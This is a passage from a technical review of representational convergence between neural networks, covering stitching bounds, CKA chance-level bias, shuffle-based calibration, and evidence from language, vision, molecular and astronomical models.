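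This is better evidence of a shared arrangement than a low stitching penalty, because the translators are trained without labels or matched examples. If the two collections had quite different shapes, nothing would indicate which region of one corresponds to which region of the other. The original translators were nonlinear, so it was unclear how much they reshaped the space. Guy Dar's follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), got comparable results with a linear map and far less computation, so the spaces seem to differ in fairly simple ways.

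The result covers only embedding models, which developers train to put passages with similar meanings close together, often using overlapping text from the web. The two collections of passages also have to be broadly alike in subject and style, or the overall shapes of their embeddings won't match. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained for other purposes or on different data, and it doesn't test whether representations of images and text share an arrangement.

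### What a stitched score licenses

Similar representations do guarantee a low stitching error, within limits that Insulla and colleagues work out. Let R_B be B's mean squared error. Let κ limit how strongly B's second half can magnify differences, so that moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most κd. Let Ã be the mean squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts B's vectors from A's. Their bound is equivalent to

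$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}}\ \le\ \sqrt{R_B}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$$

The map predicts B's usual vector with some error, and B's second half magnifies that error by at most κ. At worst, the magnified error adds to the error B already makes. If R_B is 0.04, κ is 2 and Ã is 0.01, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.2)², or 0.16. If κ were 10, the limit would be 1.44, which is too loose to be of much use. A network with many layers can have a large κ.

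The bound depends on Ã, and a high CKA score doesn't always make Ã small. In the earlier example, a representation that kept only the largest of four directions had a CKA score of 0.99 but was missing a fifth of the variance. If A is the network that lost the other three directions, no linear map can recover them, so Ã is a fifth of the variance in B's representation. As with Almudévar and Ortega's result, the guarantee needn't hold in reverse, and the noise experiments show how badly it can fail.

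A high stitching penalty is ambiguous too. Balogh and Jelasity think a high penalty in ordinary stitching can still show that two networks are not compatible, because the map failed even though it was free to produce unnatural vectors. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a map that would have worked. Starting training from the direct match, as Csiszárik and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

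A low penalty shows that, on inputs like those tested, the sender's layer contains enough information for the task, in a form that a permitted map can convert into something the receiver handles correctly. The amount of information needed depends on the benchmark. Choosing among ten equally common categories takes about 3.3 bits per photograph, and choosing among a thousand takes about 10. The representation itself may consist of thousands of numbers, and the stitched score can be perfect on either benchmark even if the two networks' representations differ in almost everything except the information needed to choose the category.

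## Does similarity rise as benchmark performance improves?

Among the models that Huh and colleagues tested in 2024, networks with higher benchmark scores represented the same inputs more similarly, both within vision and between vision and language. For newer language models, whether similarity rises with performance depends heavily on the benchmark and the captions.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment compared 78 vision models, grouped by their VTAB scores. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained in several ways. The other 61 were ResNets, an older convolutional design. One ResNet had random, untrained weights, and the other 60 had learned by contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image.

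Huh and colleagues measured competence by training linear probes on each model's representations for the 19 classification tasks in VTAB. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models, and they grouped the models by how many tasks they solved. They then measured neighbour overlap (k = 10) within each group on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365, which isn't part of VTAB. Overlap was higher in the more competent groups.

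This supports the trend claim, but the set of models is unbalanced. Of the 60 trained ResNets, 56 were each trained on a different image dataset, and many of those datasets were synthetic. The weak models may therefore have differed partly because their training images were very different. If the large vision transformers made up the top group, its members may also have been similar partly because they shared an architecture.

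The second experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia (the WIT dataset). Huh and colleagues measured language models by *bits per byte*, the number of bits needed to store each byte of a text compressed using the model's predictions. Fewer bits mean better predictions, so they plotted similarity against one minus bits per byte. Similarity rose roughly linearly with this score, and more capable vision models also matched language models better. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, matched them best, but less closely after further training on image classification.

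They also plotted each language model's similarity to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, against its scores on two other benchmarks. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with similarity on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by having the model pick the most likely continuation of a short description. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, scores stayed low across much of the similarity range and then rose sharply.

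The highest similarity in the main cross-modal experiment was about 0.16. With k = 10, an image and its caption therefore shared about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average, while shuffled pairs shared about 0.1. The overlap was clearly above chance, but most of the neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open what the remaining gap means. The upward trend can't settle the question, because it would look much the same if similarity were about to level off at 0.2.

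### Extending the line to newer models

A trend fitted to existing models makes a prediction about later ones, and Koepke and colleagues tested it. They took 19 language models from the 2024 work and fitted a straight line predicting each model's similarity to DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied the same line to 36 newer models, without refitting it, and calculated

$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

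Here aᵢ is a new model's measured similarity, âᵢ is the line's prediction for it, and ā is the new models' average similarity. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact. At 0, the line does no better than guessing the average for every new model, and below 0 it does worse. The average is a fairly demanding standard for comparison, because it can't be known until the new models have been measured.

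R² can be negative even when similarity is still rising. Suppose three new models score 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark, and the old line predicts similarities of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. If the measured values are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, the squared errors add up to 0.0014, and the squared distances of the measured values from their average add up to 0.0002. R² is therefore 1 − 0.0014/0.0002, or −6. Similarity still rises linearly with the score, but more slowly than the line predicted.

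These are the results on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Older models, neighbour overlap | Newer models, neighbour overlap | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
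| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

With neighbour overlap, the line fitted to the older models keeps some predictive value on HellaSwag and Wikitext but fails on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. With RSA and CKA, it fails on all six. The CKA results are less informative because CKA showed little trend even among the older models (R² between 0.05 and 0.32). The RSA and CKA scores also include a correction for chance, and Shi and colleagues show that this kind of correction can itself reverse a trend with model size.

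Two results give more direct evidence of levelling off. On the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, models that outperformed the strongest model from 2024 didn't have higher neighbour overlap with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves, which aren't restricted to straight lines, to the RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models, and the curves flattened over the range of the newer models on every benchmark.

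One possible explanation is *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. This might move a model's representations away from those of vision models while raising its benchmark scores. To check, Koepke and colleagues tested 25 recent models that had only been pre-trained and 20 that had also been post-trained. The line failed for both groups on all six benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, R² was −5.1 for the models with only pre-training and −11.0 for those with post-training.

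Post-training therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may contribute. Koepke and colleagues see no systematic gap between the groups, but R² was lower for the post-trained models on every benchmark. R² allows only a rough comparison because it also depends on how much similarity varies within each group. This is why HellaSwag can have a negative R² in each group but a positive one for the 36 newer models together.

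The vision model might also be limiting similarity. Similarity levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, so a larger model of the same kind probably wouldn't help, but Koepke and colleagues didn't improve the language and vision models together. In their smaller tests with video and audio, better language models matched a video model slightly more closely, but there was no trend for audio, possibly because the audio captions were so terse.

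### A positive correlation with better captions

Captions taken from Wikipedia often describe the picture poorly. In the larger collection that Koepke and colleagues assembled from the same source, two of the most common captions were "coat of arms" and "Town hall". A language model can't represent details that the caption leaves out, so poor captions could limit similarity however capable the model is.

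Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested this by varying the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, using neighbour overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time. They then correlated each language model's similarity to DINOv3 with its accuracy on MMLU:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
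|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT (short and noisy, from Wikipedia) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI (long and detailed, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of the original length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship. Correcting for chance left the DOCCI correlation at 0.66. With ARC in place of MMLU, the correlation on DOCCI was 0.73. With GSM8K, there was no significant relationship.

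The experiment also tested shortened versions of the DOCCI captions. One original caption describes a teddy bear in about ten sentences, down to the shadows on the wall behind it, while the shortest version keeps little more than the bear, its hat and its bow. Shortening the captions lowered the similarity scores, which agrees with an earlier test in which Huh and colleagues found that longer captions raised them. But the correlation between similarity and MMLU scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.59, so length doesn't explain why it was weaker on WIT and CC3M. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the captions need to be clean and visually informative.

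That conclusion is plausible but not secure, because 21 models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and −0.19 to 0.62 for CC3M, so the two overlap considerably. A paired test could still find a real difference, since the same models appear in both. But several models belong to the same families, so the effective number of independent models is smaller than 21.

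### Do the two studies conflict?

Herbst and colleagues write that the trend persists for newer language models when the captions are good enough, while Koepke and colleagues write that it doesn't extend to these models. Their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because the two groups asked different statistical questions.

A correlation across old and new models can be high even if similarity has stopped rising. Suppose four old models score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark and have similarities of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. Three new models score 65, 75 and 85, and all have a similarity of 0.16. The correlation across all seven is 0.90, even though similarity doesn't rise among the new ones. The 21 models that Herbst and colleagues used include older ones, such as BLOOMZ and the first Llama models, so their correlations don't show whether similarity still rises among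 the newer models.

The studies also agree fairly well where they overlap. On Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between similarity and MMLU score, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in similarity. For the 19 older models, Koepke and colleagues report an R² of 0.43, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The weaker correlation that Herbst and colleagues found would be expected if newer models with higher MMLU scores had stopped gaining similarity. The result for GSM8K is also poor in both studies.

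The main disagreement is therefore about what would happen with better captions. The newer models may have reached a limit set by Wikipedia's captions, in which case they would continue the trend on DOCCI. Or DOCCI may have its own plateau, hidden by pooling old and new models. Neither paper reports the test that could settle this, which is to fit a line to the older models on DOCCI and check whether the newer ones fall on it. The papers also use different vision models, and DINOv3 might leave more room for improvement than DINOv2.

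Both studies used models with public weights, because researchers need access to a model's internal activations to make these comparisons. The newest of these models are from 2025, so neither result covers the much stronger models that companies released in 2026.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models offer a test with a more objective measure of performance. *Interatomic potentials* are networks that use the positions of atoms in a molecule or material to predict its energy and the forces on each atom. Researchers can measure a model's error by comparing its predictions with the results of an accurate physical calculation.

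In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some general language models. For materials, they used CKNNA, a neighbour-based version of CKA, to measure each potential's similarity to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Potentials with smaller energy errors were more similar to UMA Medium, even within families of related models.

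Comparing each model with the best one can favour models related to it, so the result may not show whether good models resemble one another. The best model, UMA Medium, was trained partly on OMat24, the dataset that supplied the test materials. Other models trained on OMat24 had an advantage on the energy test, and the shared data could also make them more similar to UMA Medium. The same paper gives evidence that shared data affects similarity. On familiar materials, two models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than two with the same architecture but different data.

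The trend was similar for small molecules, with a model called Orb V3 as the reference, but MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the molecules' energies well even though its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models, so high accuracy on this test did not require the shared representation. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. They point out that Orb V3 does much better on a broader chemical benchmark, which supports their reading. But MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules and most of the other models on materials, so different training data could also explain the mismatch.

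The most important result for the trend claim came when Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on OMol25, a dataset of large, complex molecules very different from the materials most of the models had learned from. Almost all the models performed poorly, but their representations contained nearly the same information. The models now grouped by architecture more than by training data. The researchers interpret this as a collapse onto representations that lack the features needed to describe such molecules.

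So the poor models were dissimilar on familiar materials but similar on unfamiliar molecules. A high similarity score can mean either that networks have learned the same useful structure or that they are all missing the same things. Measures of overall arrangement gave higher similarity on the unfamiliar molecules, but the neighbour-based measure gave higher similarity on the familiar materials.

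Other researchers disagree about how similar interatomic potentials are. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that Li and Walsh could project seven such models with varied architectures onto a common space that hardly depended on the model. This fits the results of Edamadaka and colleagues.

*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) provides the conflicting evidence. It tests how well a linear map can reconstruct each of four models' representations from each of the others. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. The average error was 0.66 with one map for the whole dataset and 0.37 with a separate map for each local neighbourhood. Squaring 0.66 shows that the single map misses about 44% of the variance.

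The two sides used different measures, so both could be right. Two models might share many neighbours even if each contains much information that a linear map can't recover from the other. Chorna and colleagues also didn't test whether more accurate models were more similar, so their result is evidence against a close match, but not direct evidence against similarity rising with accuracy.

Their results do appear to conflict with the claim that training data matters more than architecture. When they compared versions of a single architecture, MACE, trained on different datasets, the average error was only 0.31. The four original models differed in both architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but architecture seems to account for much of the difference. Chorna and colleagues' explanation is that predicting energy constrains the final layers only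 weakly, so the architecture and the training method determine most of the representation. Braun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for simple networks.

### Galaxies and simulated worlds

Astronomy also provides standards from outside machine learning. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues gave telescope images and spectra (measurements of a galaxy's light at each wavelength) to eleven families of models, ranging from about ten million to ten billion connection weights. Most of the families were general-purpose, and none were trained further on astronomy for the test. The researchers then used linear probes to predict three properties of each galaxy from the models' representations: how far its light has shifted towards red, the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

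Models that predicted these properties better also had higher neighbour overlap, even when one network represented images and the other spectra. CKA showed no such relationship. This evidence is useful because images and spectra are very different as raw data, and the properties belong to the galaxies rather than to a benchmark that people wrote. It supports Gröger and colleagues' proposal that representations converge in their neighbours but not in their overall arrangement. However, larger models also predicted the properties better, so size might explain both the better predictions and the higher overlap.

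Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, asked a related question about *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. In each of their models, a fixed vision network turned an image into vectors, and a predictor used these vectors and the action to predict the vectors for the next image. They varied the vision network and trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object.

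They compared the predictors' internal representations with those of the model that had planned best overall, which used a small version of DINOv2. Over ten rounds of training, predictors built on two other vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, generally became more similar to this reference model. Those built on larger versions of DINOv2 were similar to it from the start. The predictor built on a ResNet remained dissimilar, even when they changed the reference model. With longer training, similarity scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

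This could reflect similarities between the fixed vision networks, so Li and colleagues measured those too. After one round of training, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the vision networks were, but their similarity had often recovered by the tenth round. In several cases, the predictors became less like their own vision networks over the same period, so they weren't just returning to the vision networks' arrangement. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some new similarity.

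But this similarity didn't follow task performance closely. The ResNet-based model had the least similar representation, yet it reached the goal in 76% of maze attempts, compared with 72% to 74% for the models built on the three larger versions of DINOv2. Li and colleagues accept that similarity was partly independent of planning ability.

### What a benchmark score stands for

Every trend in this section has a benchmark score on one axis, and the trend's shape can depend on which benchmark is used. One reason is *saturation*, which occurs when most models answer nearly all the questions correctly, so the score can no longer separate good models from better ones. If similarity kept rising among these models, the points would climb almost vertically at the right-hand edge of the plot.

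Saturation may also explain part of the difference between HellaSwag and the reasoning benchmarks. Koepke and colleagues note that recent models have increasingly saturated HellaSwag and Wikitext. New models can't score much better than the best older models on these benchmarks, so the trend line fitted to the older models only has to extend a short way. On a benchmark with more room for improvement, the line must extend further, and any bend in the true relationship produces a larger error. The partial success on HellaSwag is therefore weaker evidence of a continuing trend than it appears.

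A benchmark can also be too hard. If most older models score near zero on GSM8K, the score can't separate them even though their similarity to vision models varies. The sharp rise that Huh and colleagues saw on GSM8K fits this pattern. A straight line described even the older models poorly, with an R² of 0.34, so its failure among newer models is as much evidence against using a straight line as against convergence.

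A benchmark can also test abilities that have little to do with what the two kinds of data share. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this explains their results. MMLU and ARC require knowledge about the world, some of which is also visible in pictures, whereas arithmetic word problems mainly require calculation. The explanation is reasonable, though they proposed it after seeing which correlations were significant. If it is right, scores on a benchmark about how things look, such as their usual colours and shapes, should correlate with similarity to vision models even more strongly than MMLU scores do.

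Treating any one score as "capability" is also risky because the score can depend on habits that have little to do with the representations being compared. To measure similarity, researchers average a language model's vectors over the words of a caption, without asking the model to do anything. Its score on GSM8K depends on much else, including whether it writes out intermediate steps and gives its answer in the expected form. Post-training can improve these habits while hardly changing how the model represents captions. Its GSM8K score would then rise while its similarity to a vision model stayed the same. Convergence would appear to have ended on a plot of similarity against GSM8K, but not on a plot against a measure of how well the model understands captions.

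## How much of a similarity score would arise by chance?

Gröger and colleagues found that extra width (more units per layer) or depth (more layers) can raise a similarity score even when two representations are unrelated. Models that do better on benchmarks are usually both wider and deeper, so similarity scores can rise with performance even if no two models have become more alike.

### Why wide layers look similar

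Suppose the tables X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has n inputs as rows and d units as columns. Nothing connects the two tables, so one might expect a linear CKA of about zero. But the parts of the formula work out as follows (centring hardly changes them):

- Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The sum is zero on average, but it typically misses zero by about √n, so its square is about n. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about nd².
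- Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, or about n. Together, their squares add up to dn². The other entries behave like those of XᵀY and add about nd². The total is nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y.

With r = d/n, the chance level is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The expected chance score is 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs. In the comparison of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues reanalysed, the ratio of width to number of inputs, r, ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the formula gives chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89.

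The inflation comes from each input's similarity to itself. In a table of inner products between inputs for a layer of width d, an input's product with itself is about d, while its product with any other input is about √d in size. The self-similarities therefore dominate when the layer is wide. They lie on the diagonal of both networks' tables, so the tables match there no matter how one pairs the inputs.

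Width also inflates the score when two networks are similar. If linear CKA would be c with unlimited inputs, the same approximations give a measured score of (c + r)/(1 + r), where r is the width divided by the number of inputs. When c is 0.25, the measured score is 0.40 if the width is a quarter of the number of inputs, 0.63 if they are equal, and 0.85 if the width is four times as large. A family of increasingly wide models could therefore seem to converge quickly even if their true similarity stayed at 0.25.

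Real layers vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score over all possible shuffles of the pairing:

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the λᵢ are the variances along a representation's principal directions, and D is its *effective dimension*. If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, D is 50. The largest Pythia language model they tested has 4,096 units per layer, but no layer had an effective dimension above 167. Two layers with that effective dimension would have a chance level of 0.16 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.8 for pure noise of the same width. The trends in question are changes of a few hundredths, so a chance level of 0.16 is still large.

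Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 0.0098. Researchers can use the same k and n for every model, even when the models' widths differ. In Gröger and colleagues' tests on random data, RSA also stayed near zero at every width, while the chance level of a similarity score based on Procrustes distance rose with width.

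### Leaving out the self-similarities

*Debiased CKA*, described earlier, removes this source of inflation. Its scores can range from −1 to 1, and Shi and colleagues prove that their average over all shuffles is exactly zero, whatever the width. For n inputs, the standard deviation over shuffles is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

The correction matters most in neuroscience, where a brain scan gives many measurements for each of a few hundred images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. An approximation they cite for tables of unequal width puts the chance level of ordinary CKA at 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. Debiased CKA correctly showed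 no similarity at any width.

They then compared two image networks with functional MRI and magnetoencephalography recordings of brain activity in people who had looked at the same photographs. Ordinary CKA rose from the early to the late layers of both networks, but it also rose when they shuffled which photograph went with which brain response, so the rise alone does not show that later layers are more similar to the brain. For magnetoencephalography, the shuffled scores were as high as the real ones. Debiased CKA showed a small similarity for functional MRI and none for magnetoencephalography.

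Ordinary CKA can even rise when a representation gets worse. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a language model's representations increased their scores. This fits the formula above, since noise spreads the variance over more directions and so raises the effective dimension.

Debiasing corrects for a limited number of inputs, but not for recording only some of the units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the denominator stays biased when units are missing. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons, but it matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can read every unit in a layer.

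### The best of many layer pairs

The second distortion comes from searching for the best match. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared many pairs and reported the highest score. Two networks with ten layers each have 100 possible pairs, and two with 100 layers each have 10,000.

The highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would be about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Neighbouring layers of a network resemble each other, so a real search involves fewer independent tries than this. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit that holds even without independence. If μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and M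 is the number of pairs, then

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where C is a constant. They also built artificial models whose layers contained nothing but independent noise. The highest CKA between two such models was clearly greater with 128 layers each than with 2.

### Shuffling as a general correction

Debiased CKA corrects one measure and ignores the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that handles both distortions and works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For two networks and a reported maximum over layers, it goes as follows:

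1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the inputs correctly paired, and note the highest score, T_obs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, so that each photograph is now paired with a random caption. Apply the same shuffle to all of that network's layers.
3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of layers and note the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled results. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
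5. Sort the K shuffled results together with T_obs. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the result in position (1 − α)(K + 1) from the bottom, rounded up.
6. Rescale the observed score:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The 1 in the denominator is the measure's maximum. A researcher who compares only one pair of layers follows the same procedure but skips the search.

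With K = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 results, so at most ten can exceed it. If the two networks are unrelated, the correct pairing is no different from any other, so the chance that T_obs is one of those ten is at most 10/201, just under 5%.

If the highest CKA is 0.40 and the threshold τ is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Calibration changes neighbour overlap much less. An overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 becomes 0.148/0.988, or 0.15.

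The formula divides by 1 − τ because subtracting τ alone doesn't fully correct for width. In the noise model above, the measured score is (c + r)/(1 + r) and the chance level is r/(1 + r). Their difference is c/(1 + r), which still shrinks as the width grows. Dividing by the remaining range, 1/(1 + r), gives c at every width. In practice the result is slightly lower than c, because τ is near the upper end of the shuffled scores rather than at their average.

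Step 2 uses a single shuffle for all layers because the layers of a network are related. Shuffling each layer separately would give the shuffled search more independent tries than the real search had, which could make the threshold too high. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum doesn't account for searching across many pairs. In the tests with artificial models, the highest score still rose with the number of layers.

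### When shuffling sets the wrong zero

The 5% guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that if the two networks were unrelated, the correct pairing would be statistically indistinguishable from a random one. This assumption can fail when the inputs come in groups.

Suppose the inputs are ten frames from each of 100 videos, and k is 9. Frames from the same video look much alike, so in both networks each frame's nine nearest neighbours are probably the other nine frames of its video. If so, neighbour overlap is 1. Ordinary shuffling mixes frames across videos and gives a chance level of 9/999, or about 0.009, so the calibrated score is also about 1. But that score shows only that both networks place frames from the same video close together.

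Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. One can shuffle frames only within their own video, or swap whole videos while keeping their frames together. In this example, overlap stays at 1 after either shuffle, so that overlap is no evidence of agreement beyond the grouping. Near-duplicate images or multiple captions of the same photograph could cause the same problem.

Even with suitable inputs, beating the threshold only shows that two representations are related in some way. In the reanalysis of vision and language models, all 204 pairs beat it at the 5% level on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Such a relation needn't come from training, since untrained language models can be even more similar to each other than trained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, which covers 14 models and 800 problems, the average CKA was 0.86 for the untrained models and 0.61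 for the trained ones, and the average neighbour overlaps were 0.59 and 0.44. With ten neighbours, shuffled pairs would have an overlap of only about 0.013, so correcting for the shuffled baseline would remove very little of this similarity. To find out how much similarity training adds, researchers need untrained networks as a separate baseline.

### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to the comparison that had made the Platonic Representation Hypothesis well known. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues and the same maximum over layers. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' performance ranking:

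| Measure | Model pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Kernel CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The 48 pairs for Procrustes include only the DINOv2 vision models, because the calculation is expensive.

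After calibration, the measures of overall arrangement lost much of their trend, while the neighbour-based ones lost almost none. Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in overall arrangement as largely gone. This fits debiased CKA, but linear CKA still has a moderate correlation of 0.45 with performance rank, which accounts for about 20% of the variation in its calibrated scores, down from 74% before calibration.

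These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close to which, but not in the distances between them. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because he wrote about relations in the *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since representations that matched in all distances would also match in all neighbours.

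The pattern was similar for videos and captions. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability.

The evidence that networks disagree even about distances between close neighbours is weaker. It comes from kernel CKA with a very narrow kernel (σ = 0.1), which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. But when vectors are scaled to length 1, as in the protocol of Huh and colleagues, two inputs only half a unit apart have a kernel similarity of about 0.000004. The table of similarities then contains almost nothing except each input's similarity to itself, so the test might miss real agreement about local distances. With σ = 0.5, the similarity was significant, although its trend flattened among the larger models.

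### Can calibration remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that some of the lost trend could be a side effect of calibrating the highest score across pairs of layers. The chance level for CKA varies with the layers' effective dimension, whereas for neighbour overlap it is the same for every pair. When the inputs are shuffled, the highest CKA score therefore tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and that score sets the threshold. The highest score with correctly matched inputs may come from quite different layers.

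A made-up example shows what can happen when a larger model has one early layer with an unusually high chance level. For simplicity, the threshold here equals the highest chance level:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer: score (chance level) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.27 (0.25) |
| Late layer: score (chance level) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.36 (0.11) |
| Highest score | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Threshold for the highest score | 0.10 | 0.25 |
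| Calibrated highest score | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Late layer alone, calibrated | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The larger model is more similar at the late layer, even after calibration. But the calibrated maximum falls, because it subtracts the early layer's chance level from the late layer's score.

This account also changes the explanation of the depth distortion in real models. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, the average shuffled maximum exceeded the highest chance level of any single pair of layers by only 0.00006. Taking the maximum over many pairs of layers therefore added almost nothing. A deeper model gets a higher threshold if one of its layers has a high effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues could not have seen this in their artificial models, because all the layers had the same chance level.

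Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models against the same 17 vision models. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between the language models' size and their CKA score, then averaged these correlations to get a trend. A trend of 1 means that the score rose with every increase in size for every vision model.

| Family | Sizes tested | Highest score, raw | Highest score, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
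|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibration removed, reversed or greatly weakened the trend in the highest score in three of the four families. But at a fixed layer, the calibrated trend was positive in all four. Shi and colleagues conclude that whether representations converge in overall arrangement remains an open question.

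BLOOMZ fits the made-up example well. From its smallest to its largest model, the average highest score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, but the threshold rose about as much, from 0.135 to 0.184. The highest chance levels were mostly in the first two layers of the language model, while most of the highest scores came from the last tenth of its layers. When Shi and colleagues instead subtracted the threshold for the layers that produced the highest score, the trend was 0.76.

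The reversal on LLaMA-1 is more striking, but it is weaker evidence that calibration removes real trends. The highest scores and the highest chance levels came from similar layers, and the chance level grew faster than the score (0.033 against 0.014). Shi and colleagues had predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the upward trend, but doing so still gave a trend of −0.88. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero everywhere, and its highest score trended downward (−0.38) even before calibration. So the raw rise in LLaMA-1's highest scores was probably an artefact that calibration correctly removed. Similarity at the middle and last layers did rise, so whether similarity rises in this family depends on which layers one compares.

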